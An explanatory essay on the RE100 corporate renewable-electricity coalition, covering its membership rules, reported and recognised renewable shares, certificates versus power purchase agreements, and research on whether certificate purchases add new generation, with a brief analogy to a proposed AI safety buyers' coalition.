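# RE100 and corporate renewable-energy buyer coalitions as a model for collective AI purchasing

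## How renewable certificates and the RE100 pledge work

RE100 is a coalition of more than 400 companies that have each pledged to use only renewable electricity by a year they choose. Apple, Google, Nestlé, BMW and Samsung Electronics are members. Climate Group, a British charity, runs the coalition with CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from large companies through an annual questionnaire. The two organisations write the rules for what counts as renewable electricity and check members' figures once a year. They also lobby governments to make renewable power easier to buy.

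RE100 members get most of their electricity from public grids, where wind, gas, coal and nuclear plants all feed the same wires, so a company cannot choose which plant supplies it. It can buy certificates or sign contracts with particular plants, and then claim their renewable output as its own. People have long argued about how much these purchases by RE100 members change which power stations get built and run, and how much they change only what a company may write in its accounts.

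### What members promise

Climate Group and CDP launched RE100 on 22 September 2014, the opening day of Climate Week in New York, with the furniture retailer IKEA and the reinsurer Swiss Re as founding partners, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2014). Sustainable Brands' *IKEA, Philips, H&M, Mars, Nestlé Launch Campaign to Lead Business Shift* reported that the founders wanted 100 of the world's largest businesses to make the commitment by 2020. Companies were an obvious source of demand because commercial and industrial users account for around half of the world's electricity use, according to Climate Group's *About us*.

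Under Climate Group's current *RE100 Joining Criteria*, a company must use at least 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year, roughly what 10,000 American homes use. The criteria allow exceptions for smaller companies that Climate Group considers influential, for instance because they are willing to lobby in a country where it wants policy to change. They exclude companies that work only in fossil fuels, airlines, munitions, gambling or tobacco, and those that earn most of their revenue from selling power. Japanese companies need to use only half the usual amount of electricity, according to *RE100について* (2026), a slide deck from Japan's environment ministry (環境省). The deck gives the annual fee as $6,750, or $18,000 for "gold" members, who get extras such as speaking slots at events. Either fee is small for a company whose electricity bill runs to millions.

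The RE100 pledge covers all the electricity a company uses worldwide, whether bought or self-generated, including electricity used by any business in which it owns at least half. New members must normally commit to 100% renewable electricity by 2040 at the latest, with interim targets of 70% by 2030 and 90% by 2035. Until March 2025, any company could choose a target year as late as 2050. Climate Group still accepts target years between 2041 and 2050, case by case, from companies with headquarters in Asia, Africa or South America, because it thinks 2040 is unrealistic in some of those markets. Members also agree not to lobby for fossil fuels or against renewable electricity.

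Target years vary widely. Climate Group's *RE100 Members* lists 2050 for both BMW and DuPont. Canary Wharf Group, a London property company, joined in 2017 with a target year of 2012. Climate Group's *RE100 Technical FAQs* (2025) explains that a company already at 100% may join if it commits to staying there. Such a company adds its name and electricity demand to the lobbying, but joining can hardly have caused purchases it had already made.

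### What happens to a member that falls short

Missing the target carries no fixed penalty. Kimmins and Saduikyte (2021), RE100's head and its engagement manager, wrote in *What happens when members achieve (or don't achieve) 100%?* that they expected many companies to fall slightly short of 100% by their target dates. They called 80% or 90% "still highly respectable" and accepted that some members would need to move their dates. They had sensible reasons. Some governments do not let companies buy renewable power directly, which a member cannot change alone. A member might also do more good by waiting several years for a new wind farm than by rushing to buy certificates in December, as a hard deadline would encourage.

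This leniency lets companies postpone their target year without much consequence. In Climate Group's *2024 RE100 Annual disclosure report* (2025), 15 companies reported revising their target year, eight to an earlier date and seven to a later one.

Climate Group is firmer about reporting. Under its *Member accountability* (2024), it first talks to a company that fails to report and lets it include the missing year in its next report. After a second consecutive failure, the two agree on a deadline, and if the company misses it, Climate Group may end its membership. The joining criteria also let Climate Group ask a company to withdraw if it no longer meets the requirements. An advisory committee considers doubtful cases, and the company has a right to argue its side.

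Beyond that, the sanction is publicity. A company can miss its target and remain a member, but it cannot easily hide the miss. According to Climate Group's *How RE100 members are held to account* (2026), the annual table lists each member's target year, interim targets and recognised share, which is the part of its electricity use that RE100 accepts as renewable after checking its disclosure. The table also flags claims that lack data or break the rules. Climate Group used to print the companies' own percentages next to the recognised ones, but stopped with the 2025 report. A member must submit its data for checking before it can announce, with RE100's endorsement, that it has met its target.

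### How large RE100 is, and whether it is still growing

At the end of March 2026 RE100 had 443 members, one fewer than a year earlier, by the Japanese ministry's count. The yearly figures show a long slowdown in membership growth.

| End of March | Members | Change on the year | In Japan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 223 | +67 | 33 | 190 |
| 2021 | 292 | +69 | 52 | 240 |
| 2022 | 356 | +64 | 66 | 290 |
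| 2023 | 399 | +43 | 78 | 321 |
| 2024 | 428 | +29 | 86 | 342 |
| 2025 | 444 | +16 | 91 | 353 |
| 2026 | 443 | −1 | 95 | 348 |

Membership has stalled, and outside Japan it has begun to shrink. Climate Group's member list shows that at least eleven companies still joined in 2025, including the retailer ASOS and the data-centre operator Princeton Digital Group. The flat total suggests that about as many have been leaving.

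The tougher 2040 deadline may have put some applicants off, but it cannot fully explain the slowdown, because growth was already falling two years before the change. RE Action, a Japanese sister scheme for organisations too small for RE100, has also stalled, even though it still allows target years up to 2050. In the year to March 2026 it gained 31 participants and lost 36, leaving 385. 再エネ100宣言 RE Action協議会's *再エネ100宣言 RE Action 2025年度事業報告書* (2026), its council's annual report, notes that more participants than before are leaving because of cost or a change in management policy. RE100's leavers may have had similar reasons, though the membership figures do not prove it.

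The number of members is also an imperfect measure of a buyers' group. In May 2025 Climate Group estimated that its 442 members used 583 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh), about as much as South Korea. Recruitment had shifted to Asia, where 24 of the previous 32 joiners had their headquarters. One of them, a Chinese company, used 24 terawatt-hours a year, 240 times the minimum for entry. A recruit that large adds more demand than the group loses when dozens of small members leave. More recent figures are too rounded to show whether total demand is still rising. Climate Group's *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026), published in May, reports "more than 400" companies and over 500 terawatt-hours.

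The original ambition now looks modest. RE100 passed 100 members before the end of March 2018, well ahead of its 2020 goal.

### Why a renewable claim needs a certificate

Every power plant on a grid feeds the same network, and the power spreads along all the available lines according to their electrical properties, regardless of contracts. Supply must match demand from second to second. When a factory switches on a furnace, generators across the network slow slightly, and some plants then raise their output to compensate. No meter at the factory can detect whether its power came from a wind farm or a coal plant, and physically the question has no good answer. The exceptions are companies with solar panels on their own roofs or a private cable to a plant.

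The usual solution is to separate the electricity from the right to call it renewable. When a wind farm feeds one MWh into the grid, a registry issues one energy attribute certificate, which records the plant, the technology and the period of generation. Americans call it a renewable energy certificate, or REC, and Europeans call it a guarantee of origin. The wind farm sells its electricity on the market like any other plant and can sell the certificate to someone else. Whoever buys the certificate cancels it in the registry, so that no one else can use it, and claims to have used one MWh of renewable electricity.

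Renewable certificates make sense only if a single party can claim the generation. IBM's *RE100 initiative explained* lists exclusive ownership and exclusive claims among six tests of credibility, alongside reliable generation data and limits on where and when the electricity was generated. Chinese certificates long failed on exclusivity because a project could sell both a certificate and a carbon credit for the same output.

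RE100 sets loose limits on where and when the certified electricity must be generated. It treats most of Europe as one market, so a certificate from a French solar farm can cover a factory in Germany. Climate Group's *2026 RE100 Reporting Guidance* (2026) asks for generation "reasonably close" in date to the consumption. In practice, most companies use annual matching, which means they add up twelve months of electricity use and hold certificates for the same number of MWh. Wind power generated on a March night can therefore cover electricity used on a still evening in August.

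### Certificates alone, or certificates with a contract

Companies can get certificates in several ways, and how they get them matters more than the certificates themselves, which look the same in every case.

A bundled certificate comes with the electricity it describes, for example when a supplier sells a factory both under one green tariff. A company buys an unbundled certificate separately from its electricity. It keeps its usual supplier and bill, and a broker sells it certificates from a plant it has no other dealings with. The company can buy them in an afternoon at the end of the year and doesn't have to buy more the next year.

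A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a much bigger undertaking, in which a company agrees to buy one plant's output at set terms, typically for 10 to 20 years. S&P Global (2026) describes 15 to 20 years as common. In a physical PPA, the company buys the power itself, usually delivered over the grid.

In a virtual PPA, the buyer and the generator exchange money but not power. Suppose a company and a wind farm agree on $50 per MWh. The wind farm sells its electricity on the market as usual. If the market pays $40, the company pays the wind farm the missing $10. If the market pays $65, the wind farm pays the company the extra $15. The wind farm ends up with $50 either way, and the company normally gets the certificates. The company also risks paying out for years if power prices fall, which a buyer of unbundled certificates does not.

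RE100 accepts all of these, as well as electricity that members generate themselves and, under certain conditions, the renewable power that a grid delivers by default. Its sum for a member's progress is simple:

recognised share = (renewable electricity bought + renewable electricity self-generated) ÷ (all electricity bought + all electricity self-generated)

A valid MWh counts the same in the top line whether it came from a one-off purchase or a 15-year contract.

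### Two sets of emissions figures

Most companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international accounting standard. It classifies emissions from a company's own boilers, vehicles and generators as Scope 1, and emissions from producing the electricity, heat and cooling it buys as Scope 2.

Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, and the Protocol requires them to report both wherever certificates are on sale. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company used by the average emissions per MWh of its local grid, so certificates don't affect the result. The market-based method counts each MWh as zero emissions if the company holds a renewable certificate for it. Companies tend to advertise the market-based figure because certificates lower it. The Protocol's governing bodies are revising these rules, and some participants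 want to remove the market-based method.

A firm just large enough to join RE100 uses 100,000 MWh of electricity a year. If its grid emits an average of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it then buys 100,000 unbundled certificates at $2 each, it spends $200,000 and its market-based emissions fall to zero. Its recognised renewable share is 100%, provided the certificates meet RE100's rules. The firm has cut its market-based total by 40,000 tonnes at $5 a tonne, which is very cheap.

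Suppose the certificates came from a wind farm that opened eight years ago. Its fuel is free, so it already ran whenever the wind blew, and the firm's $2 did not increase its output. The coal and gas plants on the grid ran exactly as they would have without the purchase, so the grid's emissions that year were unchanged. The firm's money went to the owner of the wind farm, less the broker's cut.

In principle, the missing tonnes should turn up in other companies' accounts. Say the whole grid supplies 10 million MWh and emits 4 million tonnes. If our firm claims 100,000 MWh at zero, everyone else is left with 9.9 million MWh and the same 4 million tonnes, so their average rises from 0.4 to about 0.404 tonnes per MWh. This adjusted average, which accountants call the residual mix, is published for some grids. Elsewhere, other customers keep using 0.4, so their reported emissions add up to 3.96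 million tonnes and the remaining 40,000 tonnes go unreported.

### Additionality

Over more than one year, certificates could lead to some new renewable plants. If developers expect to keep earning the extra $2, a project that was barely unprofitable may become worth building. If power sells for $40, the $2 adds 5% to revenue, which could make a marginal project profitable but would make no difference to most.

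Additionality means that an outcome would not have happened without the purchase. Suppose our firm had instead signed a 15-year virtual PPA with a wind farm that had not yet been built, and a bank had agreed to lend the construction money because of that contract. The firm could then fairly say that it helped put a new plant on the grid. That still would not prove additionality, because the wind farm might have taken a grid connection or a site that another developer would have used. With such displacement, total supply would have grown by less than the size of the plant, or not at all.

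The firm's accounts would look the same whether it signed the PPA or bought the $2 certificates, with location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero. Under the PPA, the location-based figure would fall slightly once the new plant lowered the grid average. Judging additionality requires knowing what would have happened without the purchase, and a certificate doesn't contain that information.

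Climate Group is aware of the problem and, in its reporting guidance, asks members how their purchases help bring new capacity onto the grid. It distinguishes direct impact, where the purchase enables or finances a new plant, from indirect impact, where it only adds to the incentive to build one. In the 2024 round, 289 companies described their approach to buying with impact. But answers to the question about new capacity do not count towards the recognised share, which comes from other parts of the questionnaire. The closest the calculation comes to a test for new capacity is a limit on the age of the plants, with exceptions.

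This history matters to companies considering an AI buyers' coalition, a group that would buy AI only from developers that carry out specified safety practices and show that they have done so. Acting together makes sense because one ordinary customer has little influence over a large developer, just as one factory has little influence over a national grid. But a developer could meet a loosely written safety condition by documenting tests it already ran, much as the old wind farm sold certificates for power it was already producing. The buyers would then receive their assurance without any change in the developer's practices.

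## What RE100 members have bought

The latest full figures on what RE100 members buy are mostly for 2023 and come from Climate Group's 2024 annual disclosure report, published in May 2025. Climate Group had planned to publish the next table of members' progress in the first quarter of 2026, but its *Our publications* lists an impact report from May 2026 and no 2025 disclosure report. Japan's environment ministry (環境省) was still using the 2024 report in June 2026.

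For that report, Climate Group asked 424 companies for data and 405 supplied it. Those 405 used 545 TWh of electricity, which is more than Germany used in 2021 and about 2% of what the world generates. They claimed that 289 TWh, or 53%, was renewable. Nine years after RE100's launch, Climate Group recognised renewable purchases for 231 TWh, or 42%.

### Why RE100 recognises less than members claim

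Most of the 58 TWh gap comes from missing data. Climate Group checks claims market by market, so it needs to know how much electricity a company used and how much renewable electricity it bought in each country. Suppose a company uses 60,000 MWh in the United States and 40,000 MWh in South Korea, and buys 100,000 American certificates. Its worldwide totals match, so it may well announce that it has reached 100%. But RE100's rules don't allow American certificates to cover Korean consumption, so its recognised share is 60%. If the company reports only its worldwide consumption, Climate Group cannot make the check and recognises none of the claim.

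Claims that lacked country-level consumption data made up 12% of the total, or about 35 TWh. For the other 23 TWh, companies gave too little detail, bought more than they used in a market, or broke the rules. Buying too much is often innocent; for example, a company with a PPA may buy spare certificates in case its wind farm has a poor year. Climate Group ignores the surplus.

Eight companies gave no country breakdown of their electricity use. Together they used 57 TWh, nearly all of it by Alphabet, Microsoft, the brewer AB InBev and Starbucks. Climate Group recognised none of their renewable claims, so its figures almost certainly understate what they bought. In the previous annual report, RE100 (2024) ranked AB InBev second among members for recognised PPA purchases, with 2.4 TWh. A year later the company was not in the top ten. It could have dropped out without ending any contracts, because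 the ranking includes only recognised purchases, and without country data AB InBev had none.

In that earlier round, Alphabet and Microsoft, which used 40 TWh between them, both said they were at 100% renewable electricity but reported their use only by region. RE100 called it "impossible to assess the credibility of their claims" and partly blamed Alphabet's reporting for a fall in the coalition's recognised share, from 42% to 39%.

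If the 35 TWh without country data were all valid, the latest recognised share would be about 49%. The 58 TWh gap is therefore mainly a lack of evidence and should not be read as false claims. Companies of this size presumably know how much electricity they use in each country, but they have not shared the figures with RE100, which they chose to join, and they remain members. Alphabet and Microsoft also sell AI, so an AI buyers' coalition would be asking for safety evidence from two firms that have not given RE100 their electricity use by country.

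Missing data matter most among the companies that claim to have reached 100% renewable electricity. In the 2024 report, 78 companies said they were at 100%, and Climate Group recognised 32 at that level. The 78 used 96 TWh in total, while the 32 used only 4 TWh. The recognised companies are therefore mostly small, with average electricity use about a tenth of the average for all 78.

Many of the others were probably close. In the previous round, 79 companies claimed 100%. RE100 recognised 33 in full and another 35 at between 90% and 100%, leaving 11 below 90%. A company can easily end up at 97% if it has a few offices in countries where it cannot buy valid certificates.

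People tend to repeat the larger number. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, for example, counts 78 companies that have reached 100% renewable electricity, including Alphabet and Microsoft. Its slide uses different colours for companies whose disclosures support the claim and companies that only reported it, but the key to the colours is in a footnote.

### Certificates, supplier contracts and PPAs

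Members bought more renewable electricity through unbundled certificates than in any other way. The table gives the volumes they reported for the main routes, in TWh. The years are approximate because some companies use a different reporting year.

| Route | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbundled certificates | 73 | 96 | 108 | 39% |
| Contracts with suppliers | 36 | 56 | 80 | 29% |
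| PPAs | 64 | 73 | 75 | 27% |

Members also generated about 6 TWh themselves in 2023, and claimed about 7 TWh of renewable power that their grids delivered by default.

Over the two years, annual purchases through the three main routes grew by 90 TWh, but PPAs accounted for only 11 TWh of the increase. PPAs' share of members' renewable electricity had risen every year, from 17% in 2017 to 35% in 2021. It then fell to 31% and 27%, even though PPA volume was still growing slowly.

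Supplier contracts are hard to judge because the category covers two different products. One is an ordinary green tariff, where the supplier can change which plants it uses during the contract. The other is tied to a particular plant, usually for a longer term, and is closer to a PPA. Members bought at least 34 TWh through each. The PPA total is split almost evenly between physical and virtual contracts.

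Walmart was the largest recognised PPA buyer, with 3.5 TWh, followed by T-Mobile US with 2.4 TWh and Target with 2.1 TWh. The top ten bought about 17 TWh, less than a quarter of the PPA electricity that members reported. The list leaves out some very large buyers because they provided too little data for their purchases to be recognised.

All of these figures describe purchases, so they cannot show additionality. In Argentina, Climate Group recognised 33% of members' electricity as renewable, but renewable sources generated 34% of the country's electricity. As a group, the members had claimed roughly their proportional share. In China, members reached 59% on a grid that was 30% renewable. That is well above a proportional share, but they could have reached it entirely by buying certificates from existing plants, leaving less renewable electricity for other customers.

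The age of the plants gives a rough indication of the effect the purchases might have had. Members disclosed plant opening dates for 73% of the renewable electricity they bought, and the average plant was 13 years old. In Europe, the average opening year was 2006. A company that first bought from such a plant in 2023 cannot have helped to build it, though its money might help keep it running. Electricity bought through PPAs tends to come from much newer plants. Across all purchasing routes, 63% of purchases came from plants less than 15 years old, up from 53% a year earlier. Climate Group thinks the share rose because members were preparing for its new limit on plant age.

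Members' contract lengths would be another useful clue, but Climate Group had not yet collected that information. It said in the 2024 report that it would start.

### The same 305 companies over three reports

Changes in RE100's overall percentages are hard to interpret because the membership keeps changing. A large Korean manufacturer that joins with little renewable electricity lowers the average, even if every existing member has improved. Climate Group therefore looked separately at 305 companies that had supplied data for the 2022, 2023 and 2024 reports.

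Over those two years, the group's electricity consumption rose by more than 12%. Its claimed renewable share rose from 48% to 58%, while its recognised share rose from 41% to 44%.

The two results are further apart than they look because consumption grew. If the group used 100 units of electricity at the start and 112 at the end, the part without a renewable purchase fell from 52 units to about 47 by the companies' own claims, a drop of about 10%. By the recognised figures, it rose from 59 units to about 63, an increase of about 6%.

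The recognised figures probably understate the progress, since a company that stops reporting country data loses recognition for purchases it may still be making. Even so, the group's recognised share rose in 18 of its 20 largest markets.

At least 88 of the 305 companies bought another business, merged or sold part of themselves during the period, and Climate Group does not adjust the earlier figures. If a retailer sells a division that runs on ordinary grid power, its renewable share rises without any new purchase. If it buys a competitor, both its consumption and its share can change sharply. The 12% growth in consumption is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in the original businesses. The 305 also exclude companies that left RE100 or missed any of the three reporting rounds, and those may well have been doing worse.

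Most of the increase in the group's renewable purchases came from unbundled certificates and supplier contracts, which are easier to arrange than PPAs. PPAs added little. All 305 companies had been members for at least two years, so this does not fit well with the idea that companies start with certificates and move to long-term contracts as they gain experience.

Climate Group attributes the falling share of PPAs to RE100's growth in Asia, where companies often have few PPAs to choose from. New members there buy what is available. Existing members also bought 10 TWh more renewable electricity in Asia in the latest year, and supplier contracts made up the largest part of the increase.

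The explanation is plausible and fits the regional figures. Members' renewable share rose in one year from 25% to 36% in Japan, from 23% to 39% in India and from 30% to 58% in Vietnam. But while it explains why other routes grew faster, it does not explain why PPAs stayed nearly flat in the fixed group, which includes many European and American companies with better access to them. Timing may be part of the reason, because a PPA with an unbuilt wind farm adds nothing to these figures until the wind farm opens. Contracts signed in 2022 or 2023 could still show up in later reports.

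Individual companies' renewable shares can swing far more than the group's. In successive reports from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the share for the Japanese builder Hazama Ando goes from 90% to 16% and then to 68%. Hamamatsu Photonics, which makes optical sensors, rose from 14% to 91% in a single year. Gaps in reporting could explain some of this. The rest probably reflects certificates and short supplier contracts, which a company can start or drop from one year to the next. A company that got most of its electricity through 15-year PPAs would find it hard to fall from 90% to 16%.

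### What members say is stopping them

In the 2024 report, 269 companies described barriers to buying renewable electricity. The most common was "high cost or limited supply", which 145 companies reported in at least one market, 18 more than the year before. Eleven of the 145 were new members. The next most common barrier was a lack of ways to buy, which 112 companies reported. Forty-five had trouble buying for small sites, 44 mentioned regulation, and 23 had difficulties with buildings where a landlord controls the electricity contract.

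South Korea was the hardest market by this measure. Of the members operating there, 38% reported barriers, and only 4% got all their Korean electricity from renewable sources. Climate Group's May 2026 impact report still cites a shortage of PPA options, high costs and a limited grid as obstacles for Korean buyers.

The shortage may last for some time. Jin and Lim (2026), in *Ensuring Sufficient Renewable Energy for Korea's Climate Goals*, compared companies' likely demand with the supply in the national electricity plan. They expect PPAs to meet only about half of corporate demand for renewable electricity by 2038, even on conservative assumptions about how many companies take part in RE100. RE100 published the study and campaigns for more PPAs, so it has an interest in the result. The government announced a higher renewable target after it had finished the plan, which could narrow the gap.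 But a shortage of roughly that size would leave many Korean members dependent on other routes, even if they preferred PPAs.

Japan, by contrast, went from the most difficult market in the 2022 report to the fourth most difficult in the 2024 report, mostly because more companies reported barriers in other countries. The share of members reporting barriers in Japan fell only modestly.

The answers are hard to take at face value. "High cost or limited supply" groups companies that cannot find any renewable electricity with companies that have found some but do not want to pay for it. These are very different complaints for a coalition that lobbies governments. Companies also have an incentive to blame the market, and only 13 gave internal reasons for their difficulties.

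About 40% of the members who answered a question on costs in RE100's 2021 survey, which Japan's Ministry of the Environment (環境省) reproduces, said that buying renewable electricity had lowered their bills. RE100 singled out PPAs and self-generation as the ways to save money. This makes the lack of PPAs in countries such as Korea a more convincing barrier, since companies there miss out on what may be a cheaper product. Barriers do less to explain slow growth where PPAs are easy to get. The United States had the seventh-highest number of members reporting barriers, but these were a small share of the many members operating there, and a fairly large proportion of members bought 100% renewable electricity for their American sites.

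### Target years

The average target year across RE100 is 2035. Climate Group weights it by electricity use, so a steelmaker with a 2050 target counts for much more than a bank with a 2025 one. The unweighted average in the 2022 data was earlier, at 2031, because the biggest users tend to set the latest targets.

The average target year was the same in the last two reports, but it moved earlier for new members and later for existing ones. New members had an average target of 2038, compared with 2047 for those that joined the year before. The average for existing members slipped from 2032 to 2034. Climate Group says this delay was mainly due to growth in electricity use, particularly at large companies with late targets. Electricity due to become renewable in 2050 now makes up more of the total, which makes the average later even when no company changes its date.

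Among companies that changed their target dates, the share moving them earlier has fallen. In the previous round, RE100 counted 19 companies that moved to an earlier year and six that moved to a later one. In the latest round, eight moved earlier and seven moved later. With so few companies involved, the drop could be due to chance.

Members from Europe and North America aim to use only renewable electricity by 2028 on average, compared with 2041 for members from Asia and the Pacific. Because RE100 recruits mainly in Asia, much of the electricity demand it has added is not due to be met with renewables until the 2040s.

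The eight hospitality companies in the 2024 report had an average target year of 2022, but their recognised share was 19%, down from 72% a year earlier. Climate Group warns that one or two companies can shift the result in an industry this small, and missing data may again have contributed to the drop.

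## Whether certificates sold separately get new plants built

At $2 per megawatt-hour, the 108 TWh of unbundled certificates that RE100 members bought in 2023 would have cost about $216 million. That money can get a new wind or solar farm built only if it reaches a developer who is still deciding whether to build and who counted on it in advance, and most of it probably meets neither condition.

### Why old plants can meet new demand

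A company that only wants to cover its electricity use has little reason to pay extra for certificates from a new plant. In Europe it can buy them from old Norwegian hydropower stations, which would generate just as much electricity if nobody wanted the certificates. When demand rises, the stations' owners can sell certificates that previously had no buyer, after some paperwork. Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues, at Concordia University and the University of Edinburgh, use these certificates as their example of ones that companies on dirtier European grids can buy cheaply without adding any renewable generation.

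Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui (2018), in *Creative accounting*, use a supply curve to describe the same problem. While existing plants still have unsold certificates, extra demand only uses up the surplus, and the price covers little more than the cost of the transaction. Once the surplus is gone, the price has to rise far enough to pay for new plants. Meanwhile, subsidies keep adding renewable plants, so the surplus keeps growing. *Creative accounting* estimated that demand would have to increase a hundredfold to use it up. Of the 2,000 large listed companies in its data, 97 used certificates or similar contracts to report lower emissions. The electricity involved came to about 1% of the world's renewable generation in 2015.

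The hundredfold figure was always rough, and it is now badly out of date. It leaves out every buyer outside the sample, and it compares demand with global output, although many plants cannot sell certificates to voluntary buyers. The surplus looks far smaller in the United States. *Status and Trends in the U.S. Voluntary Power Market* (O'Shaughnessy, Jena and Salyer, 2025) estimates that voluntary buyers took about 44% of the country's renewable electricity in 2023, excluding large hydropower. Electricity suppliers took most of the rest to comply with state laws.

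American certificates still cost only about $2, even though so little is left over. Market participants told Barraza and Sequera (2025), in *Interest in future vintages grows in US voluntary REC market*, that the market had been constantly oversupplied for years. Prices may also stay low partly because buyers can easily switch to something cheaper. O'Shaughnessy (2025), in *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment*, thinks that when prices jumped in 2021, some companies with fixed budgets switched to certificates from earlier years or from large hydropower plants. If so, a price rise that might have paid for new wind farms instead leads some buyers to choose certificates from old dams.

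### What $2 is worth to a wind farm

Some unbundled certificates do come from new plants, so it is worth seeing what the money could do for one. Take a planned wind farm with a capacity of 100 MW that would produce, on average, 40% of its maximum output. Over the 8,760 hours of a year it would generate:

100 MW × 0.40 × 8,760 hours = 350,400 MWh

If power sells for $30 per MWh, the farm earns about $10.5 million a year from electricity. Certificates at $2 each bring in another $0.7 million, roughly 6% of total revenue.

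Whether $0.7 million matters depends on how close the project is to being worth building without it. Suppose the farm needs $31 per MWh over its lifetime to repay its loans and give investors their minimum return. Power sales alone leave it about $350,000 a year short, and the certificates more than cover the gap. If it needs only $29, the developer will build it anyway and the certificates are extra profit. If it needs $34, the developer won't build it even with the certificates. At these prices, certificates can determine whether a project gets built only if it needs between $30 and $32 per MWh.

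That range assumes the developer can rely on $2 for the whole life of the farm, which is rarely true. A bank wants assurance that the income will be there when loan repayments fall due, and a company that buys certificates one year at a time doesn't provide it. O'Shaughnessy cites data from a US government programme for green-power buyers showing that contracts longer than a year covered only about 15% of unbundled certificate sales.

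Suppose the farm has found a buyer for its first three years of certificates, and its investors assume the certificates will earn nothing after that. At a discount rate of 8%, $0.7 million a year for 25 years is worth about $7.5 million today, of which the first three years account for only $1.8 million. Spread over the farm's lifetime at the same rate, that is about 48 cents per MWh. Certificate income would then get a project built only if it needed between $30.00 and $30.48 per MWh, so the farm that needed $31 would not be built.

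### Certificate prices since 2010

Prices have also varied too much for developers to plan around. O'Shaughnessy puts the national benchmark at about $0.50 to $1.50 for much of the 2010s. The table adds earlier wholesale prices from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two recent Texas prices from Platts, a price-reporting service. The August 2025 figure is from Barraza and Sequera, and the December one is from S&P Global Platts' *GHG Scope 2 Guidance review results could influence US REC market* (2025).

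| Date | Price per certificate | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1.20 | US voluntary, wholesale |
| 2016 | under $0.35 | US voluntary, wholesale |
| 2021 | above $2 | US benchmark |
| 2022 | above $4 at times | US benchmark |
| August 2025 | $2.10 | Texas, non-solar |
| December 2025 | $1.95 to $2.05 | Texas, wind |

These figures are not one continuous series, but Texas is a reasonable guide to the national market. According to S&P Global Platts, Texas generated about 45% of the renewable electricity certified in 2024 by Green-e, the largest American certification scheme. Small buyers pay somewhat more. The retailer 3Degrees lists certificates for 2026 at $1.77 to $3.89, depending on quantity.

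O'Shaughnessy also compares certificate prices with prices in long-term wind power contracts. He estimates that certificates were worth about 2–5% of income from power until 2020 and 10–15% in more recent years. In the western United States, where certificates cost more, the share was above 25% between 2021 and 2023.

The 10–15% figure probably no longer holds for most of the country, because certificates have become cheaper since 2022 while power contracts have become more expensive. pv magazine USA reported that solar contracts in Texas, the cheapest region it listed, were priced at $49 per MWh in late 2025. Mercom India (2026) put the average across North American markets at $64.49 in early 2026. A $2 certificate is worth about 4% of the Texas price and 3% of the North American average. Solar contracts are an imperfect comparison for wind, but the share looks much closer to its 2010s level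 than to its recent peak.

### A test on 248 wind farms

Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014), in *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, tested the effect of certificates on 248 American wind farms registered with Green-e, most of which had opened between 2004 and 2010. For each farm, they estimated output from local wind data and calculated the price per MWh the farm would need to cover its costs and give investors their minimum return over 25 years. They compared this price with the local wholesale power price, taking into account a federal tax credit of $21 per MWh for the first ten years.

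The researchers compared projects' profitability with and without certificate income. Certificates were worth $6.70 in the West and $2.10 elsewhere, and the lower price is close to today's. Even if every farm sold all its certificates at these prices for 25 years, the extra income would make only a few unprofitable projects profitable.

Real farms could not count on close to 25 years of sales. Gillenwater and his co-authors report that developers could rarely get a voluntary certificate contract for more than three years, and that investors typically assigned no value to certificates without a firm contract. When the researchers counted only three years of income, the effect was too small to see on a graph. Gillenwater had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Probabilistic decision model of wind power investment*, which simulated investors' decisions using interviews with people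 in the wind industry.

The obvious problem with the model is that some of the farms it shows as unprofitable were built. They may have been cheaper to build than the researchers assumed, but the researchers thought it more likely that the farms had another source of income. Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a share of their power from renewables and to prove it with certificates. Suppliers have to buy these certificates whatever the price, and often do so under long contracts. Farms with almost 96% of the capacity in the sample could sell into at least one active market of this kind. On this account, developers built their farms to supply these markets and sold leftover certificates to voluntary buyers.

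That may have been true of farms built before 2011, but it explains less of today's market. O'Shaughnessy finds that about 72% of the renewable power sold to voluntary buyers in 2023 came from states with no binding requirement. Some of those farms can sell to suppliers in neighbouring states, but many were presumably built because of cheap wind, power sales and the tax credit. The credit in the 2014 model was worth ten times as much per MWh as a $2 certificate.

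Congress has since cut the credit back. According to Barraza and Sequera, a July 2025 law gave wind and solar projects twelve months to start construction to qualify for the full credit. Projects that start later can get it only if they are running by the end of 2027. Certificate income could then matter more, because more projects will be short of money, but they may be short by far more than $2 per MWh. Whitner Chase, an investment associate at a renewable energy developer, told Barraza and Sequera that higher certificate prices would be "a drop in the bucket".

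### How much of companies' reported cuts depends on certificates

Brander and his co-authors combined the American studies with a Dutch one that had also found the voluntary market unlikely to increase renewable generation. They concluded that certificates were worse than useless, because money spent on them could go to measures that work. In their example, two identical companies spend the same amount. Company A buys certificates for all its electricity and reports a 30% cut in its total emissions, though it uses as much power as before. Company B invests in efficiency and uses 10% less electricity. Fossil-fuel plants burn less fuel because of Company B, but an investor comparing the two companies' reports would prefer Company A.

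In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), Bjørn and his colleagues looked for this effect in the real accounts of 115 companies. The companies had climate targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether such targets fit the Paris Agreement. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims*, the data came from CDP. CDP is one of the two organisations behind RE100, and its data provided evidence against the way RE100 members most often buy renewable energy.

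Between 2015 and 2019, the 115 companies reported a 31% fall in emissions from the energy they purchased. Without certificates, the fall was about 10%. Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions* reports that the share of the companies' purchased energy covered by certificates rose from 8% to 27% over the same period. The researchers treated certificates from PPAs separately because they think those contracts tend to increase renewable generation.

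Even the 10% is a poor measure of what the companies did themselves, because most of it came from grids getting cleaner, which lowers every customer's reported emissions. The companies' own electricity use rose, which cancelled part of the gain.

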